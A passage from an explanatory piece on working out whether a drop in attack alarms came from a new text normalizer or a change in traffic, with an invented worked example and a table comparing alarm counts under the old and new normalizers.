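- A raw feature, such as the count of invisible characters, falls to zero everywhere. Someone has probably moved the feature calculation to after the normalizer.
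- Detectors that used to disagree now almost always agree.
- Users and staff report as many attacks as before.

If the service kept the raw text and can still run the old normalizer, it can answer most of the question by replaying both weeks of messages through both versions. In this invented example, each week has 10,000 messages, and alarms fell from 200 to 120 from the first week to the second.

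| Alarms raised | Old normalizer | New normalizer |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from the week before | 200 | 125 |
| Messages from the week after | 190 | 120 |

With the old normalizer, the two weeks have nearly the same number of alarms, so the traffic barely changed. Switching to the new normalizer removes 70 to 75 alarms in either week, which accounts for most of the drop. Reviewers can then read the messages that were flagged only with the old normalizer. If 70 of them are birthday greetings in decorative letters, the new version is an improvement. If they are attacks, the team should restore the old version or give the detector the missing feature from the raw text.

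If the numbers had been 200 and 198 for the week before and 122 and 120 for the week after, the drop would have come from a change in traffic, not from the normalizer. That still wouldn't prove there were fewer attacks, since attackers may have switched to something that neither version catches. Finding out requires people to read a sample of unflagged messages. If one unflagged message in 1,000 is an attack, a random sample of 500 will probably contain none, so reviewers should also read extra messages with unusual raw features. Daily tests with known attacks can confirm that the detectors still work, but they can't reveal a new kind of attack.

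A team that did not keep the raw text cannot replay past weeks, but it can still run the old and new normalizers side by side on incoming messages for a few weeks. This is worth doing before any upgrade.
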